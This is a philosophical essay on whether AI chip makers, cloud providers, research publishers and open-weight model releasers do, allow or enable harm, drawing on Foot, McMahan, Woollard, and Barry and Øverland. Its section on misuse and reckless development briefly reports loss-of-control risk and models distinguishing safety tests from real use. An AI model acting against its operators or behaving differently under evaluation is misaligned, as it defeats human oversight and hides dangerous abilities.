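# Enabling harm: what chip makers, cloud providers, research publishers and releasers of open AI models owe to those their products may endanger

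## Doing, allowing and enabling harm, and who supplies what in AI

In moral philosophy, enabling harm means contributing to a harm without carrying it out, either by removing an obstacle to it or by giving someone else the means. Much of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry could fit this description. Some firms design and sell the specialised chips on which AI models run, and others rent out computing power. Researchers publish methods for building models, and some developers release finished models for anyone to download. The word "supplier" here covers all of them. A supplier may never use AI to hurt anyone, yet hardly anybody could build or run a dangerous AI system without help from at least one. If other people use a supplier's product to cause a disaster, what has the supplier done wrong, if anything?

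A supplier may defend itself by saying that it killed nobody. The strength of this defence depends on whether the way a person is connected to a harm matters morally, in addition to how bad the harm is and whether the person could have prevented it. Philosophers have argued about this since Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), mostly using examples such as runaway trams and carts on hills.

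### The doctrine of doing and allowing

A person does harm when a connected chain of events leads from their action to the harm the victim suffers, and allows harm when they could have prevented it but did not. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm, other things being equal. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes alone, reject the doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes that almost all of their opponents accept it.

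Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it in the sense that two excuses work less well, according to Barry, Lindauer and Øverland in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014). These excuses are the cost to oneself of holding back and the greater good that the action would bring. Most people think that I may not break your arm to save my own from being broken, or to save the arms of two other people. Letting your arm break for either of those reasons seems more acceptable. I also owe you a good deal in compensation if I broke your arm, but may owe you little or nothing if I merely failed to prevent the break.

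A supplier would naturally offer both excuses. A chip maker that turns down a doubtful order loses the sale, and a researcher who keeps a method secret also keeps it from people who would have used it well. How far such reasons can justify the supplier's conduct therefore depends partly on which side of the line that conduct falls.

The best-known argument for the doctrine rests on pairs of cases with the same number of deaths. Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* describes one such pair. In the first case, rescuers racing in a jeep to save five people from the incoming tide hear of another person in danger elsewhere, and they drive on and leave him to die. In the second, a man is trapped on the narrow road ahead, in no danger except from the jeep, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. Both cases offer a choice between one death and five, yet most people think the rescuers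 may leave the man to die in the first case but may not drive over him in the second.

Foot's explanation is based on rights. People have rights to non-interference, which give others a negative duty to leave them alone, and they sometimes have rights to goods or services, which give others a positive duty to help. Strong enough reasons can override either kind of right, but interfering with someone typically takes more justification than withholding aid. Saving the five drowning people justifies withholding help from the man elsewhere, but it does not justify crushing the man on the road.

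Warren Quinn argued in a 1989 paper, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that non-interference should get the stronger protection because a person's body would not otherwise be their own. If others could rightly injure me whenever they would gain more than I would lose, I would have no real say over my body, and it would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this rationale doesn't single out anything special about negative rights, since one could divide rights arbitrarily, give one set priority, and defend the result just as well. The objection has some force against Quinn's argument taken alone, but it doesn't undermine the intuitions about the jeep, which would be hard to give up. Fiona Woollard argues in her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that someone who denies the difference between doing and allowing harm must hold either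 that we may kill to protect our personal projects or that we must sacrifice constantly to save strangers.

James Rachels argued against the distinction between doing and allowing harm with a pair of cases in which a man wants his young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and does nothing. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Foot answered that Smith breaches a negative duty, while Jones breaches a positive one, the duty of care owed to a child. The two breaches may be equally bad in this case, but it does not follow that they always are, or that whatever overrides one duty would override the other.

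Quinn's reply to Rachels matters more for suppliers. He held that the doctrine concerns whether an act is justified and has little bearing on blame. For example, people have a right to keep others out of their homes, which the police can override more easily than an ordinary citizen can. But when the police break in without justification, their wrong is, if anything, worse than a burglar's. How badly someone behaves in overriding a right without sufficient reason is a separate question from how much reason was required, and Quinn thought it depends much more on motive and expected harm. So if selling a chip to a future terrorist counts as allowing harm, the seller would need less reason to justify the sale than if it counted as doing harm. A seller who lacked even that much reason could still be gravely at fault.

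### Three carts and a harmful sequence

Jonathan Bennett devised the standard test cases, and later philosophers have reworked them several times. The version below comes from Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's book *Responding to Global Poverty*, as Woollard (2019) presents it in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*.

- **Push.** A cart stands at the top of a hill. Sue pushes it, and it rolls down and injures Bill, who is sitting at the bottom.
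- **Stay Back.** The cart is already rolling. Sue could put a rock in its way that would stop it, but she does not, and the cart injures Bill.
- **Remove.** The cart is rolling towards a rock that would bring it to a halt. Sue takes the rock away, and the cart injures Bill.

Nobody disputes that Sue does harm in Push and merely allows it in Stay Back, not even philosophers who think the distinction has no moral weight. Sue does harm in Push whether or not she intended or foresaw the injury, and however much she would have had to sacrifice to leave the cart alone. She does harm there because she acts and the energy of her push travels through the cart to Bill. In Stay Back, her failure to place the rock explains the injury, and no action of hers does.

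Remove has only one of these features. Sue acts, but no complete physical process runs from her through the cart to Bill, because the cart was already rolling and she didn't push it. She only took away the rock that would have stopped it. If she kicks the rock into a tree, a process connects her to the tree but not to Bill. Philosophers disagree about whether she does harm, allows it, or does some third thing. The rock is a barrier, meaning something that would have stopped a harm had it been left in place. A would-be attacker's ignorance of a technique is also a barrier, for as long as those who know the technique keep it to themselves.

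Foot's scheme has room for all three carts. She started from the thought that we trace a harm back along a particular sequence of events, as a coroner does in saying what someone died of, and she asked how a given person stands to that sequence. Over several papers she arrived at four possible relations:

- **Initiating** a sequence means setting it going, as Sue does in Push.
- **Sustaining** it means keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. If the cart were slowing to a halt on level ground and Sue gave it another shove, she would sustain it.
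- **Enabling** it means removing an obstacle that is, in Foot's words, "holding back a train of events", as Sue does in Remove.
- **Forbearing to prevent** it means declining to step in when one could, as Sue does in Stay Back.

Foot counted initiating and sustaining as ways of doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as ways of allowing it. So on her view, a person can allow harm by acting. A person can also do harm by failing to act. For example, an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, and it would be odd to say he merely allowed it to be spoiled.

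Her examples of enabling are pulling out a plug so that water flows, opening a door so that an animal gets out, and giving someone money so that he can get back on his feet. The gift of money is the closest to a supplier's business, because the giver provides a resource that another person then uses, rather than removing a rock from someone's path. A customer also differs from a cart that is already rolling, because the customer may have no harmful plan at the time of the sale and can always decide to drop one later.

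Does it matter if nothing dangerous is under way when the supplier acts? Quinn pressed a similar point against Foot. A man who normally refuels his aged neighbour's furnace rushes off one day to save some friends, and the neighbour freezes. The man has allowed a death, yet it seems strange to say that the neighbour was in danger before he left. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard answers that the timing doesn't matter. This counts as allowing because the sequence leading to the death is suitably independent of what the man does. She concedes that Foot's view is incomplete without an account of what "suitably independent" means, and this gap makes suppliers hard to classify. An attack planned and carried out by strangers looks independent of the firm that sold them their chips, but less so if they could not have mounted it without those chips.

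### Who supplies what

AI suppliers form a network rather than a single line. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped this network by extracting relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. What each supplier provides matters ethically, and so does what it can still do about it afterwards.

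Chip makers are furthest upstream. Nvidia and AMD design the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds machines that TSMC needs to do so. The chips provide compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working for weeks or months. A maker has little direct control over a chip once it has shipped, but it can refuse later orders and withhold software updates and technical support.

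Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud buy chips in bulk and rent out access to them. Some AI developers train models on these rented machines instead of their own hardware. Nearly all AI products depend on cloud providers at some point, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the parties with a stake in AI supply chains. Unlike a chip maker, a cloud provider keeps the hardware in its own buildings. It serves the customer for as long as the work continues and can withdraw that service partway through.

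Universities, national laboratories, independent institutes and AI companies publish research. In a single 2017 paper, Google researchers described the transformer, the type of network behind most leading models, and developers everywhere have built on it since. Researchers lose control of a method once they publish it, and retracting the paper does not remove the copies that readers have saved.

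Releasers of open-weight models give away the most finished product. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed during training, that determine its behaviour, and in an open-weight model anyone can download, run and modify them. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of release that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chatbots and paid access for programmers, to downloadable weights and finally weights published with the training code and data. A company that keeps the weights can monitor how people use the model and fix faults for everyone at once. After releasing them, it can do neither reliably, and users can remove the safeguards much more easily. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but a determined user will find or keep another. The releaser may attach licence conditions, but someone planning a crime has little reason to follow them.

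A single firm can hold several of these positions. Google designs chips, rents them out, publishes research and releases open-weight models. Nvidia is best known for its chips, but it is also among the 36 model developers with which Cen and colleagues began their search. What a company owes as a supplier may therefore differ from one of its products to another.

Knowledge is also spread along the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users know best what they intend to do with a system, while people earlier in the chain may know of flaws that users don't. No one controls the whole chain, so a rule that put every obligation on one party would hold it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. This is a reason to divide the obligations, but it does not show that any particular party's share is small.

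### Misuse and reckless development

One way a supplier's product can contribute to a disaster is through misuse, when someone deliberately uses an AI system to harm people. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals use AI for fraud and blackmail, and that state-associated groups use it to assist cyberattacks. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

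In reckless development, the customer builds or runs a powerful system while taking risks with other people's lives that it cannot justify, and the system causes harm that nobody intended. The gravest version is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, separately from malicious use. Malfunction and reckless development do not fully overlap, because a careful developer's system can also malfunction. Carelessness makes the customer's conduct a wrong to which a supplier might have contributed.

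The routes differ in what a supplier can find out. A terrorist will hide the purpose of an order, and may not need to order anything if a suitable model is free to download. A company that trains leading models from scratch spends hundreds of millions of dollars on each, so whoever sells or rents it the compute will normally know who it is and roughly what it is making. It is harder for the supplier to judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, and the company itself may not know. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing safety tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed until after release.

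Misuse and reckless development also differ in the intentions of the person who acts between the supplier and the victims. Someone who misuses a product intends the victims to suffer, while a reckless developer only chooses to risk harming them.

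## Is removing a barrier doing harm, allowing it, or a third thing?

The simplest cases of enabling harm involve only an agent, a barrier and a victim, as when Sue takes away the rock in Remove. If a researcher reveals a dangerous secret, any harm that follows also depends on somebody else's decision. Philosophers already disagree about Sue's case, so they are unlikely to agree about the researcher's.

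Part of the trouble is that people react differently to removals that look alike in structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy brings this out with four cases:

- **Impoverished Village** (from Jeff McMahan). You have given your accountant full power of attorney. Because of a misunderstanding, he is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save the lives of people in a remote, poor village. You phone and tell him not to.
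- **Hospital** (from Samuel Rickless). A doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator, and he will die if she disconnects him. Five more patients arrive who will die without it. She unplugs the first patient to save the five.
- **Burning Building (Enemy)** (from McMahan). A person jumps from the top of a burning building. A firefighter quickly sets up a self-standing net underneath and runs off to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy sees his chance and whips the net away, and the jumper dies.
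- **Gallows** (from Kadri Vihvelin and Terrance Tomkow). An innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose around his neck. Someone pulls the lever that opens the trap door, and he falls and dies.

In each case somebody acts, and the action takes away something that was keeping another person alive or was about to. Yet you and the doctor seem merely to allow deaths, while the enemy and the hangman seem to kill. A philosopher who gives one answer for every removal has to explain away some of these reactions. One who gives different answers has to say what makes the difference. The main positions come out like this:

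| Position | Impoverished Village | Hospital | Burning Building (Enemy) | Gallows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always doing (Quinn, Bennett) | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| Always allowing (Rickless, following Foot) | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Doing, because it starts a new sequence |
| It depends on the barrier (McMahan) | Allowing | Allowing | Doing | Doing, unless the agent owns the trap door |
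| A third category (Barry and Øverland) | Enabling | Enabling | Enabling | Probably doing, because it releases stored energy |

### Every removal does harm

On Quinn's account, a person does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to act. Sue contributes to Bill's injury by taking away the rock, which is an action, so she does harm in Remove just as she does in Push. The phone call, the unplugging, the theft of the net and the pull on the lever are all actions too. Quinn thought a person could also do harm without acting, but only when an object carries out that person's purpose. Suppose a passenger could stop a train but lets it run over a man on the track because the passenger wants to reach its destination. Quinn thought that the passenger kills the man, since the train is carrying out the passenger's purpose.

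Bennett reached the same verdicts by counting alternatives. On his view, a person does harm if most of the options open to her would have avoided it, and otherwise she allows it. (He spoke of positive and negative facts about behaviour instead of doing and allowing.) In Remove, Sue could have whistled, sat down or walked home, and the rock would have stayed where it was. Only a narrow range of movements shifts it, so she does harm. In Stay Back, she allows harm, because nearly anything she might do leaves the cart rolling.

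Quinn thought Bennett's counting goes wrong when keeping still is the unusual option. Suppose that if Henry stays completely still, dust will settle on a tiny circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Most of the ways Henry could behave would save Bill, so on Bennett's test Henry does harm by sitting there, although he seems only to let Bill die. Bennett replied that one can certainly do harm by keeping still. If I find myself sitting on your chest and don't move, I suffocate you. He thought we tend to link stillness with allowing because it is so rare for stillness to be nearly the only way to produce a result. That may explain some of the intuition about Henry, but the chest case looks like doing harm for the simpler reason that my weight is crushing you.

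Impoverished Village is a worse problem for anyone who accepts both Quinn's classification and the doctrine of doing and allowing. Few people think that you kill distant strangers by keeping your income. On Quinn's account, though, you do them harm if you keep it by correcting your accountant's mistake, and you would need the much stronger justification that doing harm requires. It is hard to believe that the justification you need could depend on whether your accountant made a mistake. Hospital raises a similar difficulty. If unplugging the first patient counts as doing harm, then the doctor's act is morally like that of Foot's rescuers if they drove over the man on the road, and it doesn't seem to be.

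A defender of Quinn can say that our reactions to these cases mislead us, or that the cases differ in some special way from ordinary removals. Bennett can respond more easily, because he thought that doing harm is in itself no worse than allowing it, and that doing harm usually seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid. His verdict on Sue therefore has no moral consequences by itself. Likewise, a supplier that learned it does harm in Bennett's sense would not yet know whether its conduct was harder to justify.

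### Every removal allows harm

Rickless defends Foot's classification of enabling as a way of allowing harm. The classification easily fits Impoverished Village and Hospital, and he has separate explanations for the two cases it seems not to fit.

Rickless argues that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment about the burning building. McMahan's original version has no enemy. The firefighter who set up the net moves it himself to catch five other people who have jumped, and he seems merely to allow the first jumper to die. Rickless thinks we should say the same of a passer-by who moved the net to save the five. If taking away the net were killing, neither of them could justify it so easily by the number of people saved.

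Some psychological evidence supports the idea that malice can have this effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fiery Cushman and colleagues found in 2008 that people's moral appraisal of an action affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing. But Rickless's comparison removes the malice and adds five lives at the same time. Suppose instead that the passer-by bears nobody ill will and takes the net to sell it. I doubt that many people would say he merely failed to help. Quinn's distinction between justification and blame gives Rickless a partial reply, because an unjustified allowing can be as wicked as a killing. Even so, taking the net seems to need more justification than refusing to fetch one, and that difference has nothing to do with blame.

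Rickless treats Gallows differently. Before anyone pulls the lever, no sequence already in motion endangers the man, so whoever pulls it starts a new one, and starting a harmful sequence is doing harm. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier. Shooting someone is clearly killing, so removing a barrier can't always be merely allowing harm. Rickless could give the same reply here, that no bullet was on its way before the trigger moved.

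This answer saves the classification only by narrowing it. One of Foot's own examples of enabling was pulling out a plug so that water flows, and that water wasn't already flowing. Rickless has to give up the example or find a difference between it and the gallows case. More importantly, the classification then depends on whether a threat was already under way when the agent acted, which is easier to tell for a cart than for a person who might one day form a plan.

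### Depending on whose barrier it is

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan looked for empirical criteria to sort cases in which someone withdraws aid or protection. He settled on three factors: whether the agent who removes the barrier also provided it, whether the barrier sustains itself or needs more from the agent to stay in place, and whether it is already operating. Removing a barrier merely allows harm if the agent provided it and it either isn't self-sustaining or isn't yet operating. Otherwise, the agent does harm.

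These factors fit people's reactions to most of the cases. In Impoverished Village the money is yours and has not yet reached anyone. The doctor in Hospital provided the respirator, and it keeps the patient alive only while the hospital devotes it to him. The firefighter who moves his net to save the five provided it himself, and it has not yet caught anybody. The enemy provided nothing, so his act counts as killing. McMahan also allows people to act for one another or as a team, which explains why it seems not to matter if a second firefighter moves the first one's net.

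The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a suggestion by Frances Kamm that would explain why it matters who provided the barrier. When an agent lets someone die, the victim loses only the life he would have had through the agent's help, and he has a weaker claim on that than on what he has independently of the agent. On this view, you have a stronger claim against me if I knock away someone else's support than if I stop holding you up myself.

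Gallows fits McMahan's criteria less well. If the hangman owns the trap door, then his property is holding the man up, and the barrier arguably needs his continued contribution to stay in place. By those criteria, he might then merely allow the man to die. But surely nobody would accept that a hangman does less to his victim because he owns the trap door.

Woollard treats ownership of the barrier as central, and illustrates this with two cases that differ only in who owns it. In both, a boulder is rolling down a slope towards Victor, who can't get out of its way. A car in its path would stop it, but Bob drives the car away and the boulder crushes Victor. Woollard holds that Bob does harm if the car is Victor's, but only allows harm if the car is Bob's own.

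To test this, she supposes that a snake has bitten Bob and he will die unless he drives to hospital immediately. She thinks he may take his own car, even though that leaves Victor exposed, but may not take Victor's. Many people will share that judgment. It fits a case invented by Christopher Boorse and Roy Sorensen, in which Sue sees a gunman about to fire in her direction and ducks, and the bullet kills Bill behind her. The barrier is Sue's own body, and few people would say she has to keep it in the way.

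Woollard's explanation is that an absence is usually too insubstantial to be a link in the chain that leads to a harm. It is more like a background condition, so someone who merely brings about an absence isn't connected to the victim by an unbroken chain. But we take it for granted that others will leave our property alone while we are using it. The absence of Victor's car from the boulder's path is therefore substantial enough to count as a link, and Bob's taking it becomes part of what kills Victor. The same holds if a third party who owns the barrier has given the victim the use of it, as the fire brigade does with its net. In Impoverished Village, by contrast, the money belongs to you, and the villagers can base a claim only on their need, which Woollard doesn't count by itself as a claim of the relevant kind.

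The ownership test classifies the same disclosure differently depending on who makes it. Suppose a laboratory discovers a dangerous method, keeps it secret for some years and then publishes it. McMahan and Woollard would have reason to say that the laboratory allows whatever follows, because the secret was its own and keeping it took continued restraint. An outsider who steals the method and posts it is closer to the enemy who takes the firefighter's net, though the world may be equally dangerous in both cases. A trader who smuggles chips past an export ban is like the outsider, since the government put that barrier there to protect people and it was not the trader's to remove. These comparisons leave out the people who later use the method or the chips.

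In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) objects to making the classification depend on ownership. He agrees that taking Victor's car is much worse than taking one's own, because it violates Victor's property rights and because leaving another person's car where it is is usually a smaller sacrifice for Bob than leaving his own. But he sees no need to conclude that these are different kinds of act, since some allowings are also far worse than others. For example, letting someone die when you could easily have saved them is worse than letting them die to keep both your legs.

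Barry also thinks that Woollard gets things in the wrong order. Philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it so that they can ask whether the difference matters morally. Everybody already agrees that infringing property rights matters, so if property helps to decide where the line falls, we would expect the line to matter and would learn little about doing and allowing by finding that it does. Woollard insists that her claim isn't purely moral. On her view, Bob must bear more to avoid taking Victor's car because taking it would count as doing harm to Victor, so the classification explains the duty. I find Barry's worry persuasive as a point of method, but it doesn't affect Woollard's practical conclusion. On either view, we need to know who was entitled to a barrier before we judge the person who removed it.

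### A third category

If some removals resemble doing harm and others resemble allowing it, perhaps they are neither. Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Barry and Øverland all argue for a third category, but they define it differently.

Hanser treats preventing people from being saved as a category separate from both killing and letting die. He thinks it is morally on a par with letting die, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needed did not belong to the agent. Hall writes of denials of resources, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three arguments he gives for treating them separately. First, he says earlier accounts failed to identify anything significant that denying someone a resource has in common with failing to act. Second, the moral status of a denial depends largely on who has a right to the resource, unlike that of ordinary doings and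 allowings. Third, the constraint against doing harm rests on personal rights that people have before any political institutions exist, while the rules about denying resources do not.

If Hall is right about the last point, what a supplier may withhold or release depends partly on a society's property rules and other arrangements. A legislature could then change the ethics of a disclosure by changing who controls the information, though it could not change the ethics of pushing a cart at someone in this way.

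In *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, Barry and Øverland use two features to distinguish enabling harm from doing and allowing it. The first is relevant action, which is present if explaining how someone was relevant to a harm means referring to something they did. The second is a complete causal process, an intact sequence of events linking that action to the harm. Doing harm involves both features, allowing harm involves neither, and enabling harm involves a relevant action but no complete causal process.

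Barry and Øverland developed this account to judge the trade policies of rich countries. A country that bombs a poor one, or that pollutes the sea and poisons its people through the fish they eat, does harm. If it puts a tariff on food from the poor country, farmers there may lose the sales that would have kept them alive, but no causal process runs from the tariff to their deaths as one does from the pollution. The tariff blocks something that would have prevented the deaths. Barry and Øverland conclude that newspapers are wrong to say that tariffs and subsidies kill the poor, although the countries that adopt them do contribute to the deaths. Because the account was meant for governments and markets, it is a more promising model for the AI industry than one designed only for examples about carts.

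Whether removing a barrier counts as doing harm depends largely on what makes a causal process complete. Push involves a transfer of energy, but Barry and Øverland also count a process as complete if it releases energy already stored. In their view, someone who opens a dam and floods a town does harm, although the energy was already in the water. They say the same of Dislodge, in which Sue removes a rock that was holding the wheel of a cart at the top of a hill. By this reasoning the hangman also does harm, since the lever releases a body that the trap door was holding up. So does the gunman in Schaffer's argument, because the trigger releases energy stored in the gun and the cartridge.

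Woollard asks what energy transfer and energy release have in common that lets both complete a causal process, and whether anything else could do so. Without an answer, it is hard to see why Dislodge and Remove should be classified differently, since in both cases Sue takes a rock out of a cart's way and the cart rolls on down the slope. Woollard also finds the appeal to energy too narrow. A registrar can marry two people by pronouncing them married, a donor can send money through a bank's website, and a parliament can change people's lives by enacting a law. Each of these acts can be a link in an intact sequence, though it would be odd to trace the energy through it.

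Her objection clearly applies to AI. When a stranger downloads model weights that a developer has uploaded, tiny electrical signals pass through equipment that neither of them owns. We could not work out what the developer had done by tracing those signals. Woollard proposes keeping the form of the definition but replacing the complete causal process with an intact sequence, which she analyses in terms of the substantial facts described earlier. Someone would then enable harm if their action is relevant to it but no intact sequence links the two. On her version, Bob enables harm when he drives off in his own car but does harm when he takes Victor's, so removing a barrier only sometimes counts as enabling harm.

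The two sides also disagree about whether enabling is separate from allowing. Woollard classes it as a kind of allowing, though she thinks that allowing harm through an action is morally different from allowing it through inaction. Barry replies that enablers, unlike allowers, "give rise to cost", meaning that the victim would have been better off if the enabler had not been there. Bill can make this complaint against Sue in Remove, but not in Stay Back, where the cart would have hit him whether or not she was on the hill. Barry and Øverland therefore hold that an enabler must sacrifice more to avoid the harm than an allower must, but less than someone who would be doing the harm.

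Barry and Øverland make a related point against Hanser and Rickless. Suppose an obstacle is protecting Jack, and John moves it to protect Bobby and Bill instead. Many people think John may do this to save the greater number, which is the reason for treating enabling like allowing. Some disagree, and Barry and Øverland think their objection is reasonable because Jack was under no threat until John came along. If John instead found all three drowning, Jack in one pool and the other two in another, hardly anybody would object to his saving the two.

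The test of absence works well for Jack, but it is awkward to apply when the agent supplied the barrier, because we have to decide which things to imagine away along with the agent. If we imagine away only Bob, his parked car still protects Victor. If we imagine away Bob and everything he brought with him, the boulder kills Victor anyway, so Bob did not make him worse off by coming and going. The same question arises about your income in Impoverished Village and about the doctor's respirator. The natural answer is to imagine away the things that belong to the agent. Ownership then affects whether someone gives rise to cost, even though Barry wanted to keep it out of the classification.

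McMahan, Woollard, Hanser, Hall and Barry use different labels, but they all think that removing a barrier is harder to justify when the victim or a third party was entitled to it than when it belonged to the agent. They disagree about whether this is because the agent does a different kind of thing or a worse thing of the same kind. A supplier can often decide how careful to be without settling that disagreement.

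### How ordinary people classify the carts

Barry and Øverland support their third category with evidence about how people without philosophical training use the words. Barry and colleagues ran three experiments on the cart cases, replacing Sue and Bill with John and Tom. They added a fourth case, Interpose, in which a cart has accidentally started rolling and Tom will be safe if he can get out of its way. John puts down a rock that stops Tom from escaping, and the cart injures him.

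Each case came in two versions, making eight in all. In the knowing version, John knew that Tom would be injured and could easily have behaved differently. In the innocent version, he didn't know about the danger and nobody could have expected him to. Each experiment recruited 240 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned 30 of them to each version. Each person saw only one version and could take part in only one experiment.

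In the first experiment, participants chose whether the case was best described as doing harm or allowing harm. The second experiment added "enabling harm" as a third option. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom for the injury.

| Case | Version | Chose "allowing" (two options) | Chose "enabling" (three options) | Mean rating for compensation |
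|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Knowing | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Push | Innocent | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Interpose | Knowing | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose | Innocent | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Remove | Knowing | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove | Innocent | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Stay Back | Knowing | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Stay Back | Innocent | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |

When people had only two options, their answers put Remove between Push and Stay Back. Controlling for whether John knew of the danger, the odds that someone would call Remove "allowing" were more than three and a half times the odds for Push, but about a ninth of the odds for Stay Back. Barry and colleagues take this as a sign that the two traditional categories do not fit.

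When "enabling" was available, it was the most common answer for both versions of Remove and Interpose. But for the knowing version of Remove, eleven people chose "enabling", ten "doing" and nine "allowing", which is close to what random choice would produce. Across both versions, people were clearly more likely to choose "enabling" for Remove than for Stay Back. The difference between Remove and Push narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

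A more serious difficulty is that 53% of participants also chose "enabling" for the innocent version of Push. Push is Barry and Øverland's model of a complete causal process, and they hold that judgments about it don't change with what the agent knew. In these experiments the judgments changed a good deal, and in the first one 43% of people said that the innocent John had allowed the harm. It looks as though many participants used "enabling" as a gentler word for conduct they did not want to blame. This gives some support to Rickless, who thinks that blame affects how we classify removals. In Remove, four-fifths of people chose "allowing" over "doing" when John was innocent, but little more than a third did when he knew what would happen.

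The compensation ratings are better evidence for a third category, because they don't depend on what anyone thinks the word "enabling" means. When John knew what he was doing, participants thought he owed Tom nearly as much for removing the rock as for pushing the cart, and clearly more than for standing by. When he was innocent, they thought he owed about as little for removing the rock as for standing by, and much less than for pushing the cart. The average rating fell by 3.4 points from the knowing to the innocent version of Remove, compared with 1.3 for Push and 1.6 for Stay Back. If removing the rock were simply doing harm or simply allowing it, we would expect the drop to match the one for Push or Stay Back.

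The experiments don't quite support the conclusion that a firm which knowingly removes a barrier owes about as much as one that does the harm itself, while a firm which had no idea owes about as little as a bystander. With 30 people for each case, the lack of a significant difference between 6.17 and 5.87 does not show that the two kinds of conduct are morally equal. In the knowing version, refraining also required little sacrifice, so the results can't separate the effects of knowledge and ease, or show how much someone should sacrifice to avoid enabling harm. The experiments also tested only certainty and blameless ignorance, whereas a company that sells to thousands of customers may be confident that a few are dangerous without knowing which.

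According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers in this debate are trying to capture part of commonsense morality but accept that common intuitions about particular cases can be wrong. On that view, the survey ratings are evidence that ordinary people treat removals as distinct when deciding who should pay, but they can't show that people are right to do so.

Borderline cases may have no correct classification. Colombo (2018) argues in *The Doing/Allowing Distinction* that when people call something a doing or an allowing, they base that judgment on how the agent caused the outcome and on what they expected the agent would do and should do. In clear cases these considerations support the same answer, and nearly everyone agrees. In controversial cases people notice different things, often because the story leaves out relevant details. Colombo still thinks that doing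 harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but where people persistently disagree, she recommends examining the details that divide them instead of insisting on either label.

This seems sensible advice for judging a supplier, and it suggests asking what the supplier knew and who was entitled to the barrier before arguing over a label. The cart cases don't help much beyond that, because almost every supplier's case involves someone else's choice that leads to the injury, and none of the eight cart cases does. The cart was either already rolling or set going by John himself. No participant had to say what John would owe if he had handed something to another man who then decided to hurt Tom with it.

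## Supplying the means to someone who then chooses to do harm

A shopkeeper sells a man a knife, and the man kills his neighbour with it. The shopkeeper differs from Sue, who moved the rock out of the cart's path, in two ways. First, he supplied a means of doing harm rather than removing an obstacle to it. Second, the man could have chosen not to kill anyone with the knife, while the cart was bound to roll on once the rock was gone. AI suppliers are like the shopkeeper in both respects.

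### Is a missing tool a barrier?

The real barrier was the shopkeeper's control over the knives on his own shelf. We could fit the sale into the cart cases by treating the man's lack of a knife as the barrier. He couldn't have stabbed anybody without a knife, and the shopkeeper sold him one. But this description is slightly strained, because a lack is not an object like a rock.

If that is the barrier, it belongs to the shopkeeper and lasts only as long as he refuses to sell. McMahan and Woollard would then have to say that he merely allows harm by selling, as Bob does when he drives off in his own car. A chip maker could make the same argument about its chips, and a laboratory could make it about a model it had trained.

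That is too easy, because ownership explains why Bob may withdraw his car, which Victor had no right to be protected by, but doesn't obviously explain why someone may contribute his property to an attack. Bob's car plays no further part in Victor's death once Bob has driven it away, whereas the shopkeeper's knife is used to stab the neighbour, who never needed it to stay safe. Kamm's idea that a person who is let die loses only what the agent's help would have given him doesn't fit either, unless not arming someone's enemies counts as helping him, which would implausibly mean that every ironmonger in town is helping to keep us alive.

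On a different reading, the knife is part of the harmful sequence. Woollard holds that a person does harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts leads from their behaviour to the harm. Woollard explains in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023) that a fact can be substantial simply by being positive, meaning that it is a fact about what is the case rather than what is not. The shopkeeper hands over a knife, and the man holds it, decides to stab his neighbour, and does so. All of these facts are positive, including the man's decision, so the definition, taken literally, makes the shopkeeper a doer of harm. Woollard's main examples have one agent and one victim, and the definition would need an extra clause about other people's choices to avoid this result.

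Whether a supplier provides the energy that causes the harm is no better a guide to whether they do harm or only enable it. Someone who sells petrol to an arsonist supplies the energy that burns the house down, while someone who sells a knife to a murderer supplies none. Surely both sellers only enable harm. If supplying the energy made the difference, renting out a computer and the electricity to run it would be a different kind of act from publishing the program that runs on it.

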